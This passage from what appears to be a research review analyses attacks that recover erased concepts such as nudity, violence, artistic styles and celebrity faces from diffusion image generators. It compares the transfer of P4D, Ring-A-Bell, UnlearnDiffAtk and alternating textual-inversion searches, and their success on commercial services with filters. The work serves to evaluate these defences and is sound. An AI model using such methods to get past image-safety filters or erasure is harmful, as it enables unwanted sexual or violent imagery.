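| Negative prompt | 4.21% | 5.26% | 34.74% | 31 |
| CA | 58.95% | 56.84% | 89.47% | 31 |
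| FMN | 37.89% | 37.89% | 68.42% | 31 |

The smallest gain, on ESD, is nearly four standard errors. Disturbing the prompt doesn't by itself explain the gains, since QF-Attack halved the success rate on ESD and had little effect on the other models except SLD-Max. SneakyPrompt, which searches for prompts that get past image filters, scored 12.63% on ESD and 3.16% on SLD-Max, about the same as ordinary prompts.

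The high scores for CA and FMN are weak evidence that Ring-A-Bell defeats erasure. Hsu and colleagues, who included both methods for completeness, say that neither removes nudity or violence effectively. With ordinary prompts, CA produced nudity slightly more often than the unerased model did. The evidence therefore has to come from the results for ESD, SLD and negative prompting.

Hsu and colleagues also report a "union" score, which counts a starting prompt as a success if any of three Ring-A-Bell versions works. It reached 55.79% on ESD and 57.89% on SLD-Max. Ordinary prompts had only one try each, so these scores have no proper baseline.

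Given the same starting prompts as Ring-A-Bell, P4D reached only 21.05% on ESD under Ring-A-Bell's strict count, even though it had used ESD's weights. Under the looser criterion from the P4D paper, it reached 66.31%. The table's row labels seem to be swapped, so this paragraph follows the paper's text. The two criteria may differ in more than the detector, because Ring-A-Bell's own figures under the looser criterion are identical to its union scores.

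### Do the prompts simply ask more strongly?

The first row of the table suggests a rival explanation. Ring-A-Bell's prompts raised the rate from 52.63% to 93.68% even on the unerased model, where there is no erasure to overcome. Perhaps the prompts just express nudity more strongly than ordinary I2P prompts, many of which only hint at it, and this is why the erased models also produce more of it.

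In its simplest form, this explanation is that each method blocks a fixed share of what the unerased model would draw. Dividing each erased model's rate by the unerased model's rate should then give the same result for both kinds of prompt. The table below gives these ratios for nudity and violence. Hsu and colleagues tested violence with 250 other I2P prompts and the Q16 classifier.

| Model | Violence, ordinary prompts | Violence, Ring-A-Bell | Nudity as a share of the unerased rate | Violence as a share of the unerased rate |
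|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased | 60.4% | 96.4% | – | – |
| ESD | 42.4% | 54.0% | 24% → 38% | 70% → 56% |
| SLD-Max | 16.0% | 19.2% | 4% → 45% | 26% → 20% |
| SLD-Strong | 20.8% | 50.0% | 24% → 65% | 34% → 52% |
| SLD-Medium | 34.0% | 76.4% | 58% → 98% | 56% → 79% |
| Negative prompt | 28.0% | 80.0% | 8% → 37% | 46% → 83% |
| CA | 62.0% | 97.6% | 112% → 96% | 103% → 101% |
| FMN | 50.4% | 79.6% | 72% → 73% | 83% → 83% |

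FMN fits the simple explanation almost perfectly. Its nudity rate rose by 31 points, but the share it let through did not change. CA blocked almost nothing in either case. The nudity results for ESD, SLD and negative prompting don't fit the explanation. The clearest exception is SLD-Max, whose share rose from 4% to 45%.

For violence, ESD and SLD-Max blocked a larger share of Ring-A-Bell's prompts than of ordinary ones. Ring-A-Bell's 3.2-point gain on SLD-Max is within sampling error. QF-Attack reached 56.0% on ESD, slightly more than Ring-A-Bell, while barely changing the rate on the unerased model (62.0%). So there is little sign that Ring-A-Bell found anything special about violence that survives in ESD. The contrast between nudity and violence may reflect the version of ESD as much as the concept, because Hsu and colleagues trained the layers outside cross-attention to erase nudity and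 the cross-attention layers to erase violence.

The violence scores depend on the detector too. The rate on ESD reached 66.0% when all the sentence pairs concerned blood, but fell to 54.0% when they also covered firearms and robbery. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to Q16 recognizing blood very easily.

A rising share doesn't rule out prompt strength altogether, because strength need not act in proportion. Negative prompting is a good example. Suppose that the unwanted text moves the noise prediction by one unit in some direction, and the user's prompt moves it by $k$ units in the same direction. The guidance formula then gives a total movement of

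$$1 + \alpha(k - 1).$$

With $\alpha = 7.5$, a prompt with $k = 0.8$ ends up at $-0.5$, away from the unwanted content, while one with $k = 1.2$ ends up at $2.5$, well toward it. Real predictions don't lie along a single line, but the example shows how a moderately stronger prompt could get past the block. SLD has a similar weakness in principle, because its correction also switches off past a threshold.

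Hsu and colleagues varied how much of the concept vector they added, which is close to a direct test for a threshold. For violence, adding more raised the success rate from 66.0% to 80.0% on negative prompting and from 36.4% to 50.0% on SLD-Strong. The unerased model, already near its ceiling, rose only from 93.6% to 96.4%. A threshold would produce this pattern. For nudity, adding more made no consistent difference to the success rates on ESD, SLD-Max or negative prompting. The test is imperfect because the search can only approximate the vector with real words, so adding more of the vector doesn't guarantee a stronger prompt.

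The best evidence that prompt strength alone does not explain transfer comes from a comparison that Hsu and colleagues made for another purpose. They turned the same kind of concept vector into words with two search algorithms, their usual genetic algorithm and PEZ. For nudity, both sets of prompts succeeded 93.68% of the time on the unerased model. On ESD, the genetic algorithm's prompts succeeded 35.79% of the time and PEZ's 11.58%. On negative prompting, the order reversed, with 34.74% for the genetic algorithm and 56.84% for PEZ. Both differences exceed three standard errors. If only strength mattered, the stronger set should have done better on both targets. The particular words must also matter, and their effect must depend on the erasure method.

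A cleaner test would use plainly worded prompts that produce nudity on the unerased model as often as Ring-A-Bell's do, and then compare the two sets on every erased model. Hsu and colleagues did not run one. Their evidence for other kinds of concept is even weaker, because they give no success rates and only show example pictures in which Ring-A-Bell brings back cars on ESD, and Van Gogh's style on ESD, CA and FMN.

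The baseline remains relevant after 2023 because Ring-A-Bell became a standard fixed prompt set. *Empty SPACE* tests nudity erasure with 285 Ring-A-Bell prompts, three for each of the original 95.

### From ESD to a model trained on filtered pictures

Zhang and colleagues' search, UnlearnDiffAtk, does use an erased model's weights. It takes a picture $x$ that contains the erased concept, adds known noise $\epsilon$, and looks for a prompt $c'$ under which the erased model predicts that noise well:

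$$\min_{c'}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{erased}}(x_t, c')\big\|^2 .$$

A low error means that, for the model, the prompt describes the picture well. Unlike P4D, the search needs no second generator for comparison, and the picture can come from anywhere. Against ESD, pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 worked about as well as pictures from version 1.4, with success rates for nudity of 73.94% and 76.05% respectively. The search only adds a few tokens to the original prompt, so every recovery prompt still contains the original request.

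To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues took the nudity prompts from an ESD model based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran them on three versions of Stable Diffusion and on FMN-erased copies of each.

| Stable Diffusion version | Unerased | Erased by FMN |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 90.27% | 81.69% |
| 2.0 | 42.48% | 39.44% |
| 2.1 | 54.87% | 49.30% |

The two columns seem to cover different sets of prompts. The percentages for unerased models correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 113, and those for FMN to whole numbers out of 142, the full number of nudity prompts. ESD failed to block 29 of the 142 even without an attack, which leaves 113. The difference between the columns therefore can't measure FMN's effect. These percentages also aren't transfer rates as defined earlier, because both sets appear to include prompts for which the search on ESD had failed.

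The only result for transfer between two erasure methods on the same base model is the 81.69% on FMN 1.4. This is slightly lower than the 88.03% of original prompts on which FMN failed with no attack, so the added tokens brought no gain. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) also found FMN weak against nudity, with 334 detections on I2P prompts compared with 376 for the unerased model. Zhang and colleagues chose FMN for the newer versions because its code was easier to run on them than ESD's. P4D's prompts gave similar results on the FMN copies, at 83.80%, 40.84% and 47.18%.

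The unerased models are more informative. Version 1.4 learned nudity and had nothing erased, so it gives an upper reference point. Version 2.0 roughly shows how a model behaves when it has seen much less nudity in training. If erasure removed what a model had learned, an erased model should respond to recovery prompts more like version 2.0 than like version 1.4. UnlearnDiffAtk's 76.05% on ESD is well above the 42.48% on version 2.0, which suggests that ESD keeps much of what it learned. But the search had fitted its prompts to ESD, so the comparison is biased toward that conclusion.

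Version 2.0 also differs from version 1.4 in ways other than its exposure to nudity. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a new text encoder, OpenCLIP, so tokens chosen for the old encoder may have a different effect. The company's next announcement, *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), acknowledges that the adult-content filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data. A model that is worse at drawing people will draw fewer naked people, regardless of how much it has learned about nudity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the filtering, which they note also harmed version 2.0's image quality.

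Versions 2.0 and 2.1 use the same encoder, so comparing them avoids that difference. Stability AI made version 2.1 by training version 2.0 further with a looser filter. The model card, Hugging Face's *coreml stable diffusion 2 1 base*, gives the filter's cutoff as 0.1 for version 2.0 and 0.98 for version 2.1, on a scale where higher scores mean a picture is more likely to be explicit. Success rose from 42.48% to 54.87%, as one would expect if exposure to such pictures matters. But with 113 prompts, the difference is a little under two standard errors, and the extra training itself may have contributed.

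Zhang and colleagues don't report success rates without an attack for the newer versions, but other experiments allow a rough estimate. Gandikota and colleagues found that version 2.0 produced 52% as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4 did from ordinary I2P prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts succeeded on version 2.0 at 47% of their rate on version 1.4. For version 2.1, the corresponding figures are 52% for ordinary prompts, based on the detections in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, and 61% for UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts. The prompts and detectors differ, so these ratios are weak evidence, but the recovery prompts seem to lose about as much effectiveness on a filtered model as ordinary requests do. That would make sense if the recovery prompts succeeded on filtered models mainly because of the original request each still contains.

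### What random text can do

Zhang and colleagues also tested how far the search itself was responsible for the success on ESD. With up to 40 tries per prompt, the same number as the search had steps, adding random text produced these results for nudity:

| Method | Success on ESD |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 20.42% |
| Original prompts, new random seeds | 14.01% |
| Random added text | 57.75% |
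| P4D | 69.71% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 76.05% |

Random text did far better here than in the P4D experiments, where inserting random tokens worked for 14.13% of ESD's starting prompts. The number of tries probably explains much of the difference. If the random-text score includes the 29 prompts that needed no attack, as the search scores do, random text succeeded on 53 of the 113 blocked prompts and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 79. On that assumption, random text achieved about two-thirds of the search's gain without any optimization.

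The score for new seeds isn't comparable with the others because it is the average success rate per image, so a prompt that works on one seed in 40 adds almost nothing to it. Counting every prompt that worked on at least one seed would give a higher, possibly much higher, figure. Some of the success of random text may come from the repeated tries rather than from the text.

Zhang and colleagues ran these controls only on ESD, the model used in the search. They did not try random text on the other versions of Stable Diffusion or on the FMN copies, so the transfer results have no matching control for the effect of disturbing the prompt.

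## Tests on commercial image services

In the experiments so far, the researchers ran the models on their own computers and knew what each erasure method had changed. On a commercial service, they can only enter a prompt and see whether they get an image or a refusal. Ring-A-Bell and P4D both tested their prompts on such services in 2023 and 2024.

### P4D's prompts on DALL·E 3, SDXL and Midjourney

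Chin and colleagues tested the commercial services with the P4D-K prompts that had produced nudity on all four of their open models. The results date from about March 2024, when the team last accessed the services' websites.

| Model | Success rate | Successes, if there were 114 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 8.77% | 10 |
| SDXL (Stability AI) | 56.14% | 64 |
| Midjourney | 30.70% | 35 |

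The paper gives only percentages, so the counts are inferred from 114, the smallest number of prompts that fits all three rates. The collection held about 120 universal P4D-K prompts, so a few seem to be missing from the test. If the counts are right, chance can't explain the ranking, because the 22-point gap between DALL·E 3 and Midjourney is more than four standard errors.

Chin and colleagues conclude that their prompts work across architectures, since Midjourney doesn't belong to the Stable Diffusion family. They may be right, but every P4D-K prompt still contains the original request, and the team reports no baseline test of how often the original requests alone produced nudity on the same services. The prompts were also highly selected. P4D-K took 886 searches, and Midjourney's 35 successes are 4% of that number, although some prompts the team didn't try there might also have worked.

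The paper lists SDXL as a closed model, but Stability AI has published its weights. The team may well have run those weights directly, since the paper cites a research article for SDXL and the services' websites for the other two. If so, the 56.14% success rate was measured without commercial safeguards, on a newer base model from which nobody had erased nudity. It is close to the 54.87% that UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts achieved on unerased Stable Diffusion 2.1.

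About 44% of the prompts that had worked against four protected models failed on SDXL, which was probably unprotected. A recovery prompt can fail on an unfamiliar generator because that generator was trained on different images or encodes text differently. Some of the failures on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney may also be due to these differences rather than to safeguards.

DALL·E 3 refused some prompts. For most of the rest, it returned pictures without nudity, which Chin and colleagues describe as "effectively erasing" the concept. The phrase describes only the pictures, since the team had no way to find out how OpenAI kept nudity out of them.

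### Ring-A-Bell's edited prompts

Hsu and colleagues had tried four services by September 2023: Midjourney, OpenAI's older DALL·E 2, Runway's Gen-2, and SDXL through a website called Clipdrop. The first three of these blocked nearly all of the nudity prompts in their original form, so the team edited most of them until the services produced the images. Their table gives the average number of edited tokens per prompt:

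| Service | Edits for nudity | Edits for violence |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 44.5 | 35.5 |
| Midjourney | 36.75 | 5.25 |
| Gen-2 | 33.5 | 4.5 |
| SDXL | 1.33 | 0 |

The table covers the effort behind successes but not how many prompts never worked, so none of these numbers is a transfer rate. Editing a prompt until a particular service accepts it is also adaptive search, and a success after more than 30 changes is weak evidence about the prompt that Ring-A-Bell originally found. For unedited nudity prompts on the first three services, the team's own account implies a transfer rate close to zero.

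The samples may also have been tiny. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts behind each average, but every average in the table is a whole number or ends in a quarter, a third, a half or three quarters, which is consistent with averaging over three or four prompts.

DALL·E 2 needed the most edits, especially for violence. Hsu and colleagues attribute its resistance partly to its training data, from which OpenAI had removed adult content, and argue that the other services draw whatever gets past their checks. But a stricter filter on DALL·E 2 would also have increased the number of edits needed. DALL·E 2 eventually drew both concepts, so filtering the training data can't have made it completely unable to draw them.

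### Getting past a filter and recovering a concept

Erasure removes some of a model's ability or tendency to draw a concept, and a recovery prompt brings it back. A filter blocks a request before it reaches the generator or withholds the picture afterward, and the generator may be unchanged. If a prompt gets past a filter and an unerased model draws nudity, the prompt has not recovered an erased concept.

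Getting past a filter and recovering an erased concept can also call for different prompts. SneakyPrompt, a search designed to get past filters, did about as well as ordinary prompts on ESD and SLD-Max. P4D searches for prompts that match the denoiser's behavior but does not exclude words that a filter would catch, so its prompts may be blocked.

Let $a$ be the share of prompts that a service accepts, $g$ the share of accepted prompts for which its model draws the concept, and $b$ the share of those pictures that the service then shows. The success rate that an outsider measures is

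$$S = a\,g\,b .$$

Erasure affects only $g$. Midjourney's 30.70% could come from an unerased model that draws nudity for 90% of accepted prompts, behind filters that let about a third through, or from a model that draws nudity for 31% of prompts and has no filters. Counting refusals separately would help but would not determine all three unknowns, because refusals, harmless pictures and successes add up to 100% and so provide only two independent numbers.

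Even $g$ has several possible causes. A model may draw no nudity because its developer erased the concept, because its training data contained very little of it, or because its text encoder maps the prompt to a different concept. A service may also rewrite the recovery prompt, so the model never receives the original.

One might hope that a no-attack rate would solve the problem, as it largely does for open models. An experiment in the Ring-A-Bell paper suggests otherwise. Hsu and colleagues ran the nudity prompts on unerased Stable Diffusion and on ESD, with and without an image filter that checks finished pictures:

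| Configuration | Ordinary prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unerased, no filter | 52.63% | 93.68% | 41 |
| Unerased, with filter | 7.37% | 30.53% | 23 |
| ESD, no filter | 12.63% | 35.79% | 23 |
| ESD, with filter | 5.26% | 9.47% | 4 |

The middle two rows show the same gain, 22 more successes out of 95 prompts, but Ring-A-Bell overcame erasure in only one of them. The model in the other row had a filter but had not been erased. Ring-A-Bell's prompts made that model draw nudity more often, and the filter blocked only 67% of the nude pictures, compared with 86% for ordinary prompts. A reader could not tell from the success rates in these two rows which model had been erased. The unerased model's 30.53% is also almost the same as P4D's success rate on Midjourney, so an unerased model behind a single filter can produce a score like Midjourney's.

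The filter's effect also depended heavily on the concept. On the unerased model, it only reduced Ring-A-Bell's success rate for violence from 96.4% to 82.8%. If Midjourney and Gen-2 use filters that mostly detect nudity, that would explain why they required so few edits for violence, regardless of what their models had learned.

### How developers guard current generators

OpenAI has since replaced its DALL·E models. According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*, ChatGPT got a new image generator in early 2025, and further versions followed that year. Midjourney and Runway have also released newer models. The figures from 2023 and 2024 therefore describe services that have changed since the researchers tested them, except for SDXL, whose published weights are the same.

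Developers' own documents best describe how current generators are guarded. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company uses safety classifiers to reduce harmful and sensitive material in the training data. A language model then checks each request before it reaches the generator. Another model, trained to reason about content policies, checks all text and images that go into the generator and the picture it produces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card (April 2026) describes a similar sequence of checks. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* reports that Google also filtered its training data to remove unsafe and violent images.

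OpenAI doesn't mention concept erasure in the Images 2.5 card. Its safety tests cover the whole system, using prompts that the company designed to produce forbidden images. For sexual content, the safeguards on the Sunburst version of the model blocked 89.1% of prompts, while 10.4% returned a safe image and 0.52% displayed an unsafe one. These percentages are consistent with a test of 193 prompts in which one unsafe image was displayed.

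The card doesn't separate requests that the safeguards stopped before generation from pictures that they withheld afterwards, so it shows almost nothing about the model's own behavior. If every block came before generation, the model made only 21 pictures, of which one (about 5%) was sexual. If every block came afterwards, and the filter withheld only pictures that broke the rules, the model drew sexual content for 173 of the 193 prompts, or 90%. Both extremes are unlikely, but the published figures don't rule out either. For violence, the same calculation gives a range of about 1% to 17%, which is narrower because most of those prompts led to a safe image.

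The card is one version behind, because OpenAI released the next generator in November (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for that generator.

*GenBreak* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful prompts developed on open models also worked on newer commercial services. The tests in *TY=>0* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) included transfer between current commercial models. Neither study tested erased concepts.

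### What a clean test would need

A clean test of erasure in a commercial generator would need two copies of the model, one with the concept erased and one with it intact, which only the company could supply. Experimenters would fix the recovery prompts in advance and run them unedited on both copies, with every filter switched off. They would do the same with ordinary requests for the concept and with shuffled versions of the recovery prompts, and make the same number of pictures for each.

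The unerased copy is needed to show whether the model ever learned the concept and whether the prompts suit its text encoder. If the recovery prompts fail there, their failure on the erased copy is not evidence about the erasure. The result would be informative if the recovery prompts succeeded on both copies while ordinary and shuffled requests succeeded only on the unerased one.

The experimenters could then switch the filters back on one at a time and record which one stopped each request. They would need to keep the pictures that the filters withheld, since a nude picture from the erased copy counts as a failure of erasure even if no user sees it. They would also need to record the date and the exact version of every layer, because a company can change its service without telling anyone, and even P4D's universal prompts mostly failed on a later copy of ESD.

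Researchers outside the companies can run much of this test on SDXL. They could erase nudity from one copy of the weights, leave a second copy unchanged, and try the universal P4D-K prompts on both. The 56.14% from 2024 would be a first estimate for the unerased copy.

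## Where transfer failed in 2024 and how it was restored

In April 2024, Han and colleagues reported that recovery inputs found on one erased model often fail on models erased by other methods. They tested inputs on models erased by UCE, ESD, FMN and CA, all built on Stable Diffusion v1.4. The transfer tests of 2023 had left out closed-form erasure and mostly concerned nudity. Han and colleagues tested five concepts: dogs in general, the English springer (a breed of spaniel), Van Gogh's style, nudity, and Barack Obama's face. They also devised a search that uses no erased model, and the inputs it found recovered all five concepts from all four models.

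### Prompts found on ESD

Han and colleagues generated the recovery prompts by running UnlearnDiffAtk on their ESD model. Each cell below shows the percentage of images that showed the concept, with ordinary prompts before the arrow and with the recovery prompts after it.

| Concept | UCE | ESD (source) | FMN | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 → 37 | 16 → 57 | 65 → 64 | 12 → 62 |
| English springer | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 69 → 70 | 1 → 2 |
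| Van Gogh's style | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Nudity | 0 → 0.7 | 10.4 → 13.5 | 56.0 → 75.9 | 2.2 → 3.5 |
| Barack Obama | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Recovery prompts raised the nudity rate over ordinary prompts by 0.7 percentage points on UCE, 1.3 on CA and 19.9 on FMN. The first two gains amount to one or two images. The gain on FMN is about three and a half standard errors, but FMN already produced nudity for more than half of the ordinary prompts. The percentages are consistent with totals of 134 images for ordinary prompts and 141 for recovery prompts, so the two rates are not exactly comparable.

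On ESD, the source model, there were no successes for the springer, Van Gogh or Obama, so there is no transfer rate to calculate. The zeros in those rows reflect the failed search and are not evidence about transfer. For nudity, 19 of the 141 images succeeded on ESD, but ordinary prompts would have produced about 15 successes in a set of that size, which leaves perhaps four real recoveries.

The search clearly worked on ESD only for dogs, and those prompts transferred. They raised the success rate by 37 points on UCE and by 50 on CA, where they succeeded slightly more often than on ESD. But prompts that work well on the model they were found on don't always transfer. In Han and colleagues' appendix, prompts found on CA raised the rate for jeeps from 0% to 61% on CA and from 4% to 27% on ESD, but didn't raise it on UCE.

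Ring-A-Bell's prompts, which need only a text encoder, did better for nudity. They raised the nudity rate from 10.4% to 31.9% on ESD and from 2.2% to 51.1% on CA, but produced no nudity on UCE. The CA result is better evidence of transfer than the 2023 result, because the copy of CA in the original Ring-A-Bell experiments had barely erased nudity. Ring-A-Bell never recovered Obama either.

Han and colleagues conclude that narrow concepts are easier to erase and harder to restore, and that a string of real tokens can't describe a particular face accurately enough. The comparison between dogs and springers fits this, but the two concepts were also tested with different detectors. The dog detector accepts any breed, while the springer classifier has to pick that breed out of the ImageNet categories. If an erased model drew some other spaniel, the image would count as a dog but not as a springer.

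### Embeddings learned on each model

Recovery embeddings largely avoid the problem of a weak source. Han and colleagues used textual inversion to learn embeddings on each of the four erased models and tested them on all four. The table gives the percentage of images that showed the concept, with results on the source model in bold.

| Concept | Learned on | UCE | ESD | FMN | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
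| Van Gogh's style | UCE | **31** | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| | ESD | 34 | **32** | 9 | 81 |
| | FMN | 1 | 9 | **51** | 60 |
| | CA | 26 | 3 | 1 | **44** |
| Nudity | UCE | **20.9** | 60.4 | 82.8 | 50.0 |
| | ESD | 3.7 | **70.1** | 79.1 | 42.5 |
| | FMN | 1.5 | 34.3 | **70.9** | 19.4 |
| | CA | 5.2 | 67.2 | 76.1 | **64.9** |
| Barack Obama | UCE | **56** | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| | ESD | 67 | **18** | 6 | 59 |
| | FMN | 0 | 5 | **56** | 47 |
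| | CA | 10 | 0 | 0 | **41** |

Most of these embeddings worked on at least one other model and failed, or nearly failed, on another. The hardest target model depended on the concept. UCE was the hardest for nudity, while ESD and FMN were the hardest for Van Gogh and Obama. For dogs, every embedding succeeded at least 70% of the time on every model. Transfer was difficult for springers, where embeddings from the other three models succeeded on FMN 16% to 50% of the time, less often than ordinary prompts, which succeeded 69% of the time.

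As in the P4D experiments, transfer depended strongly on direction. Embeddings of Obama learned on ESD succeeded 67% of the time on UCE and 59% on CA, but those learned on UCE or CA never succeeded on ESD. For both Van Gogh and Obama, embeddings from ESD did better on UCE and CA than on ESD itself. Recovery inputs seem to be hard to find on ESD, but those found there work unusually well on the other methods.

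For nudity, embeddings learned on CA worked 67.2% of the time on ESD but only 5.2% of the time on UCE, even though CA and UCE both edit the key and value matrices in cross-attention. The version of ESD that Han and colleagues used for nudity does not change cross-attention. These results also count against the theory that an input transfers when two methods change the same part of the model.

These percentages may be less certain than the number of images implies, because each row seems, from the description, to come from one learned embedding or very few. A hundred images from the same embedding show how reliably that embedding works, but a second run of the search might find an embedding that transfers differently.

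### Separate clusters

To explain the failures, Han and colleagues plotted embeddings that recover Obama. Those learned on each erased model form a separate cluster. Embeddings learned on the unerased base model also form a cluster, which overlaps with CA's.

They suppose that a concept's embeddings are densest around the embedding of its name, and that a search on the base model tends to settle there. Most erasure methods take the name as their input, so they erase the region around it most thoroughly. On this account, an embedding that works on several erased models would have to lie farther out, where the concept has fewer embeddings. An ordinary search rarely gets that far because it stops at the first good solution, close to the name.

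Han and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation but report no measurements of density or of distance from the name. One of their experiments supports it. Embeddings of Obama learned on the base model recovered him from CA, whose cluster overlaps with the base model's, but rarely worked on most of the other erased models. If the explanation is right, CA must have erased less of the region around the name than the others did. That would fit the table above, where CA was the easiest target for both Van Gogh and Obama.

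However, separate clusters can't explain why transfer depends on direction. The distance between ESD's cluster and UCE's is the same in both directions, yet embeddings of Obama transferred from ESD to UCE 67% of the time and never from UCE to ESD. The clusters show where each search stopped, which may be a small part of the space in which a model is vulnerable. UCE responded to embeddings from ESD even though the searches on UCE had ended elsewhere. A better explanation may be that each erased model still responds to a large set of inputs, and that most of the inputs that work on ESD also work on UCE, but few that work on UCE also work on ESD.

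Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) partly support this picture in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They learned embeddings on an ESD model from many random starting points and found one that recovered Van Gogh's style near every point they sampled. Each embedding stood for the whole encoded prompt, which allows more freedom than a single made-up word, but the result still suggests that working inputs are widely scattered and that any clustering may come from the search method as much as from the model.

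### Erasing and searching in turn

The remedy follows from the account of the concept's name. If an ordinary search stops too close to the name, the experimenter can block each solution and make the search continue. Han and colleagues begin with a copy of the base model and some pictures of the concept. They learn an embedding that makes the copy draw the concept, and then train the copy to stop responding to it. The next search has to find something else, which they erase in turn, and so on. The objective is

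$$\min_{v}\,\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon,t}\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}\big(x_t, f(p, v)\big)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $v$ is the embedding, $\theta$ is the copy's weights, and $f$ is the text encoder, which receives a neutral prompt $p$ with $v$ added as a word. The experimenter adds noise $\epsilon$ to a picture $x$ of the concept. The minimization is ordinary textual inversion, and the maximization changes the copy so that $v$ no longer describes the pictures well.

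Maximizing the error directly would ruin the copy, because a model can raise its error by predicting nonsense. Han and colleagues therefore train the copy to ignore $v$, so that it predicts the same noise with the made-up word as without it. They assume that the prediction for the neutral prompt is at least a distance $d$ from the true noise. By the triangle inequality, the error under $v$ is then at least $d$ minus the gap between the two predictions. Closing that gap guarantees a large error without damaging the rest of the model.

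This erasing step resembles CA, with the neutral prompt in place of an anchor concept. The search therefore practices against something similar to one of its four targets, although it never uses a target's weights. The results were:

| Concept | UCE | ESD | FMN | CA | Average | Average for ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 96 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 94.5% | 23.3% |
| English springer | 47 | 13 | 90 | 21 | 42.8% | 17.8% |
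| Van Gogh's style | 38 | 34 | 54 | 55 | 45.3% | 0% |
| Nudity | 41.8 | 72.4 | 87.3 | 58.2 | 64.9% | 17.2% |
| Barack Obama | 39 | 32 | 81 | 70 | 55.5% | 0% |

The resemblance to CA doesn't seem to be the main reason for the success, since the embeddings recovered Obama most often from FMN. The most striking result is for nudity on UCE, where the alternating search achieved twice the rate of embeddings learned on UCE itself, which reached only 20.9%. No input from another erased model had exceeded 5.2%. Evidently, an ordinary search with full access to a model can miss much of what the model can still generate.

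The alternating search had a smaller advantage elsewhere. For nudity, it averaged 72.6% on ESD, FMN and CA, compared with 64.4% for the embeddings learned on UCE. For Obama, the best source was ESD, whose embeddings averaged 44% on the other three models, compared with 63% for the alternating search.

Han and colleagues tried the alternating search on five more celebrities and ran the resulting embeddings on the unerased base model as an upper reference. On average, the embeddings produced the right face in 90.8% of the base model's images, compared with 70.9% on UCE, 63.3% on ESD, 63.7% on FMN and 84.1% on CA. They therefore worked on each erased model at least two-thirds as often as on the base model, while ordinary prompts never exceeded 3% on an erased model. Monet's style was harder to recover, at 50% on the base model and between 9% and 29% on the erased ones.

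The test may not have been fully independent of the target models, because the alternating search produces a long series of embeddings and the paper gives no rule for choosing among them. In a separate experiment on Obama, Han and colleagues ran successive embeddings on the erased models and recorded the celebrity detector's scores. If they used such scores to choose the embeddings for the main results, the target models influenced the choice. Selection is unlikely to explain all of the transfer, because the scores rose gradually as the search went on, and embeddings from a search without the erasing step stayed weak on most of the models.

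### Why the results differ from those of 2023

P4D's prompts transferred from ESD to SLD more than 94% of the time, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk's prompts gained almost nothing on UCE and CA, partly because the attack was already weak on ESD, the source model. UnlearnDiffAtk reached 13.5% on ESD in Han and colleagues' test, compared with 76.05% when its designers, Zhang and colleagues, ran it on their own copy of ESD.

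Stricter measurement probably accounts for some of that drop. On the FMN model that both teams used, ordinary prompts scored 88.03% in the earlier test and 56.0% in the later one. Reducing 76.05% in the same proportion gives about 48%, still far above 13.5%. The rest may be because Han and colleagues trained their own copy of ESD, or because of the random seeds, since Zhang and colleagues kept each prompt's original seed.

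Later tests suggest that UnlearnDiffAtk works reliably under its original conditions but poorly outside them. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) quotes success rates of 73.24% and 80.20% on ESD from two other teams. Ordinary prompts succeeded 20.42% and 21.10% of the time in those tests, almost exactly as often as in the original experiment, so the prompts and the model were probably the same. Beerens and colleagues used longer prompts, a different detector and ten images per prompt, and counted every image. In their test, UnlearnDiffAtk reached 19.2% on ESD, compared with 49.2% for ordinary prompts.

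The discrepancy for Van Gogh is even larger. Zhang and colleagues' searches succeeded for 32% of prompts on ESD, 56% on FMN, 77% on CA and 94% on UCE. Han and colleagues ran the same search on each of their own four models, with the same style classifier, and recovered nothing. Their copies had probably lost more of the style to begin with, since ordinary Van Gogh prompts worked 62% of the time on Zhang and colleagues' copy of UCE and never on Han and colleagues' copy.

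The two sets of results also count transfer differently. *Prompting4Debugging* reports transfer only for prompts that had already worked on the source, and counts a prompt as successful if any of three images showed nudity. Han and colleagues counted every prompt, and their percentages are consistent with one image per prompt. If they had tested P4D, they would have included prompts that failed on ESD, and its 94.90% transfer rate from ESD to SLD-Max could have fallen to about 48%. But the method of counting doesn't account for the gap between the results. Only one of UnlearnDiffAtk's 141 images showed nudity on UCE, and five did on CA. Even if all of these came from the 19 prompts that had worked on ESD, counting only those prompts would give transfer rates of 5% to UCE and 26% to CA.

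Differences between the target models explain much of the variation, as transfer rates tended to be high where the erasure was already weak. Many of P4D's starting prompts got past SLD in their original wording, and the same was true of FMN in the 2024 test, where the recovery prompts reached 75.9%. In contrast, Han and colleagues' copies of UCE and CA blocked nearly all ordinary requests for nudity.

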